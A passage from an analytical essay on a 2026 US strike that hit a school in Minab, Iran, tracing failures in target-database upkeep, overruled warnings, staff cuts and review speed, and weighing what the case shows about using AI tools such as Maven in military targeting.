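| Upkeep of the target database | Failed, years before the war | When anyone last reviewed the entry |
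| The analyst's note of 2019 | Failed, because it had no route to the target list | Whether anyone tried to get the entry changed |
| Warnings about old data | Overruled | Who received them, and why they went ahead |
| Legal review | Probably failed, for lack of correct information | What the lawyers saw |
| Last review before the strike | Failed or outrun | How long anyone spent on this target |
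| Civilian-harm review | Removed | Whether a full team would have reached Minab in time |
| Maven's warnings | Never existed, by Palantir's account | What the screen showed about the age of the data |

Speed has attracted the most attention. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence, and that mistakes were bound to follow. The order for a large assault came only in the last days of February, and personnel had much less time to choose targets than in earlier wars.

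The need for speed explains less about the Minab strike than it would about a strike on a moving target. The base was a fixed site that had been on American lists for years. An extra day of review might have sacrificed some surprise, but planners could have started with recently confirmed fixed sites and left those with old imagery for the second day. If the campaign moved faster than reviewers could check targets, that was because commanders chose a pace without first finding out how many targets the reviewers could handle. Commanders would not have had that choice with a mobile missile launcher or an incoming attack.

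The removal of staff is the most clearly documented failure, with an inspector general's report and a headcount from Central Command's chief. But it explains only why one more group of people did not look. Before the cuts began, several people who looked, or could have looked, had the chance to find the school.

The oldest failure therefore deserves the most weight. For about nine years, the military had no dependable way to update the list it would use in a war when facts about a building changed. Once the bombing started, the remaining reviewers had little chance of making up for that. The cuts had removed the people most likely to ask who was in the building, and the pace gave everyone else less chance to ask. The warnings fit none of the three explanations neatly. If CNN's sources are right, people with the formal authority to order a recheck heard the argument for one and declined, overriding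 a safeguard that was working.

### What the case can show about agents

The Minab strike tests the belief that armed forces' procedures and cross-checks will catch a plausible error before it kills someone. An ordinary error, an old entry in a file, got past a well-funded professional targeting organisation with lawyers and rules. An AI agent's mistake would have entered the same organisation and met the same checks. The strike provides no error rate for AI agents, because no agent handled the target all the way from the database to the missile, and it cannot show that an agent would have done worse than the people did.

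One strike cannot show how often checks fail. Journalists and investigators are studying Minab because the checks failed there, and a target that a reviewer removed from the list before a strike would not have made the news.

The United States has poor records of the errors that its checks caught or missed. Cooper said in May that he knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation from 13,629 munitions, and that the military had no means of corroborating reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Airwars has recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran. These are allegations of varying quality, and not all will prove to be targeting errors, but the gap between one investigation and several hundred alleged incidents is too large to support any claim that the checks were working. The Army stopped funding the shared database that might have narrowed that gap.

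The same lack of records weakens both claims that AI reduced harm and claims that it increased harm. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that Maven made targeting more accurate or reduced harm, which is a fair answer to advocates who say it did. But deaths can also rise because there are more strikes, and Maven supported almost all of the 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). Without a reliable count of errors per strike, nobody can separate the effect of the software from the effect of using it to hit many more targets.

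Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience such deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged. An AI tool that copies the existing work will make that kind of error faster. Lewis considers checking the results afterwards more important than the choice between a human and a machine, and he says militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm.

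An agent with different instructions could challenge the assumption instead of copying it, by searching maps, business listings and recent images for reasons to remove each fixed target from the list. Software could easily run a thousand such searches, which would exhaust a person. Albergotti's sources are persuasive on this point because the evidence about the school was public and finding it mostly required patience.

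Using an agent to check targets would face practical obstacles. Searching the open internet for places a military is about to bomb could warn the enemy, so a headquarters would have to copy maps and listings onto its secret network beforehand and keep them current. Many bases are in towns, so an agent that reported every school within a few hundred metres would produce far more alarms than Central Command's one remaining specialist could read. The agent would also need permission to hold a target until a person had answered its objection, because an analyst had already found the school in 2019 and another accurate note in a separate system would have achieved no more than the first.

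The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that human analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendations. At Minab, they would also have had to question the military's own database, which is probably harder because it was not known for containing made-up information. An officer who has heard about hallucinations may be wary of a chatbot's statement but accept the same statement when an agent has copied it from an official record.

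US strikes continued after some Pentagon personnel learned of the error. They knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, according to Bloomberg, and an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also reports that the military had evidence almost immediately. By 11 March, US forces had struck 5,500 targets, according to an earlier Inquirer article. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public accounting after grave civilian harm.

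Any commander would find it hard to halt all strikes in the first week of a war, since the enemy would use the time. A narrower rule could have suspended strikes only on fixed sites whose imagery was as old as Minab's. Central Command could have applied it the same afternoon if its database recorded when someone had last looked at each building.
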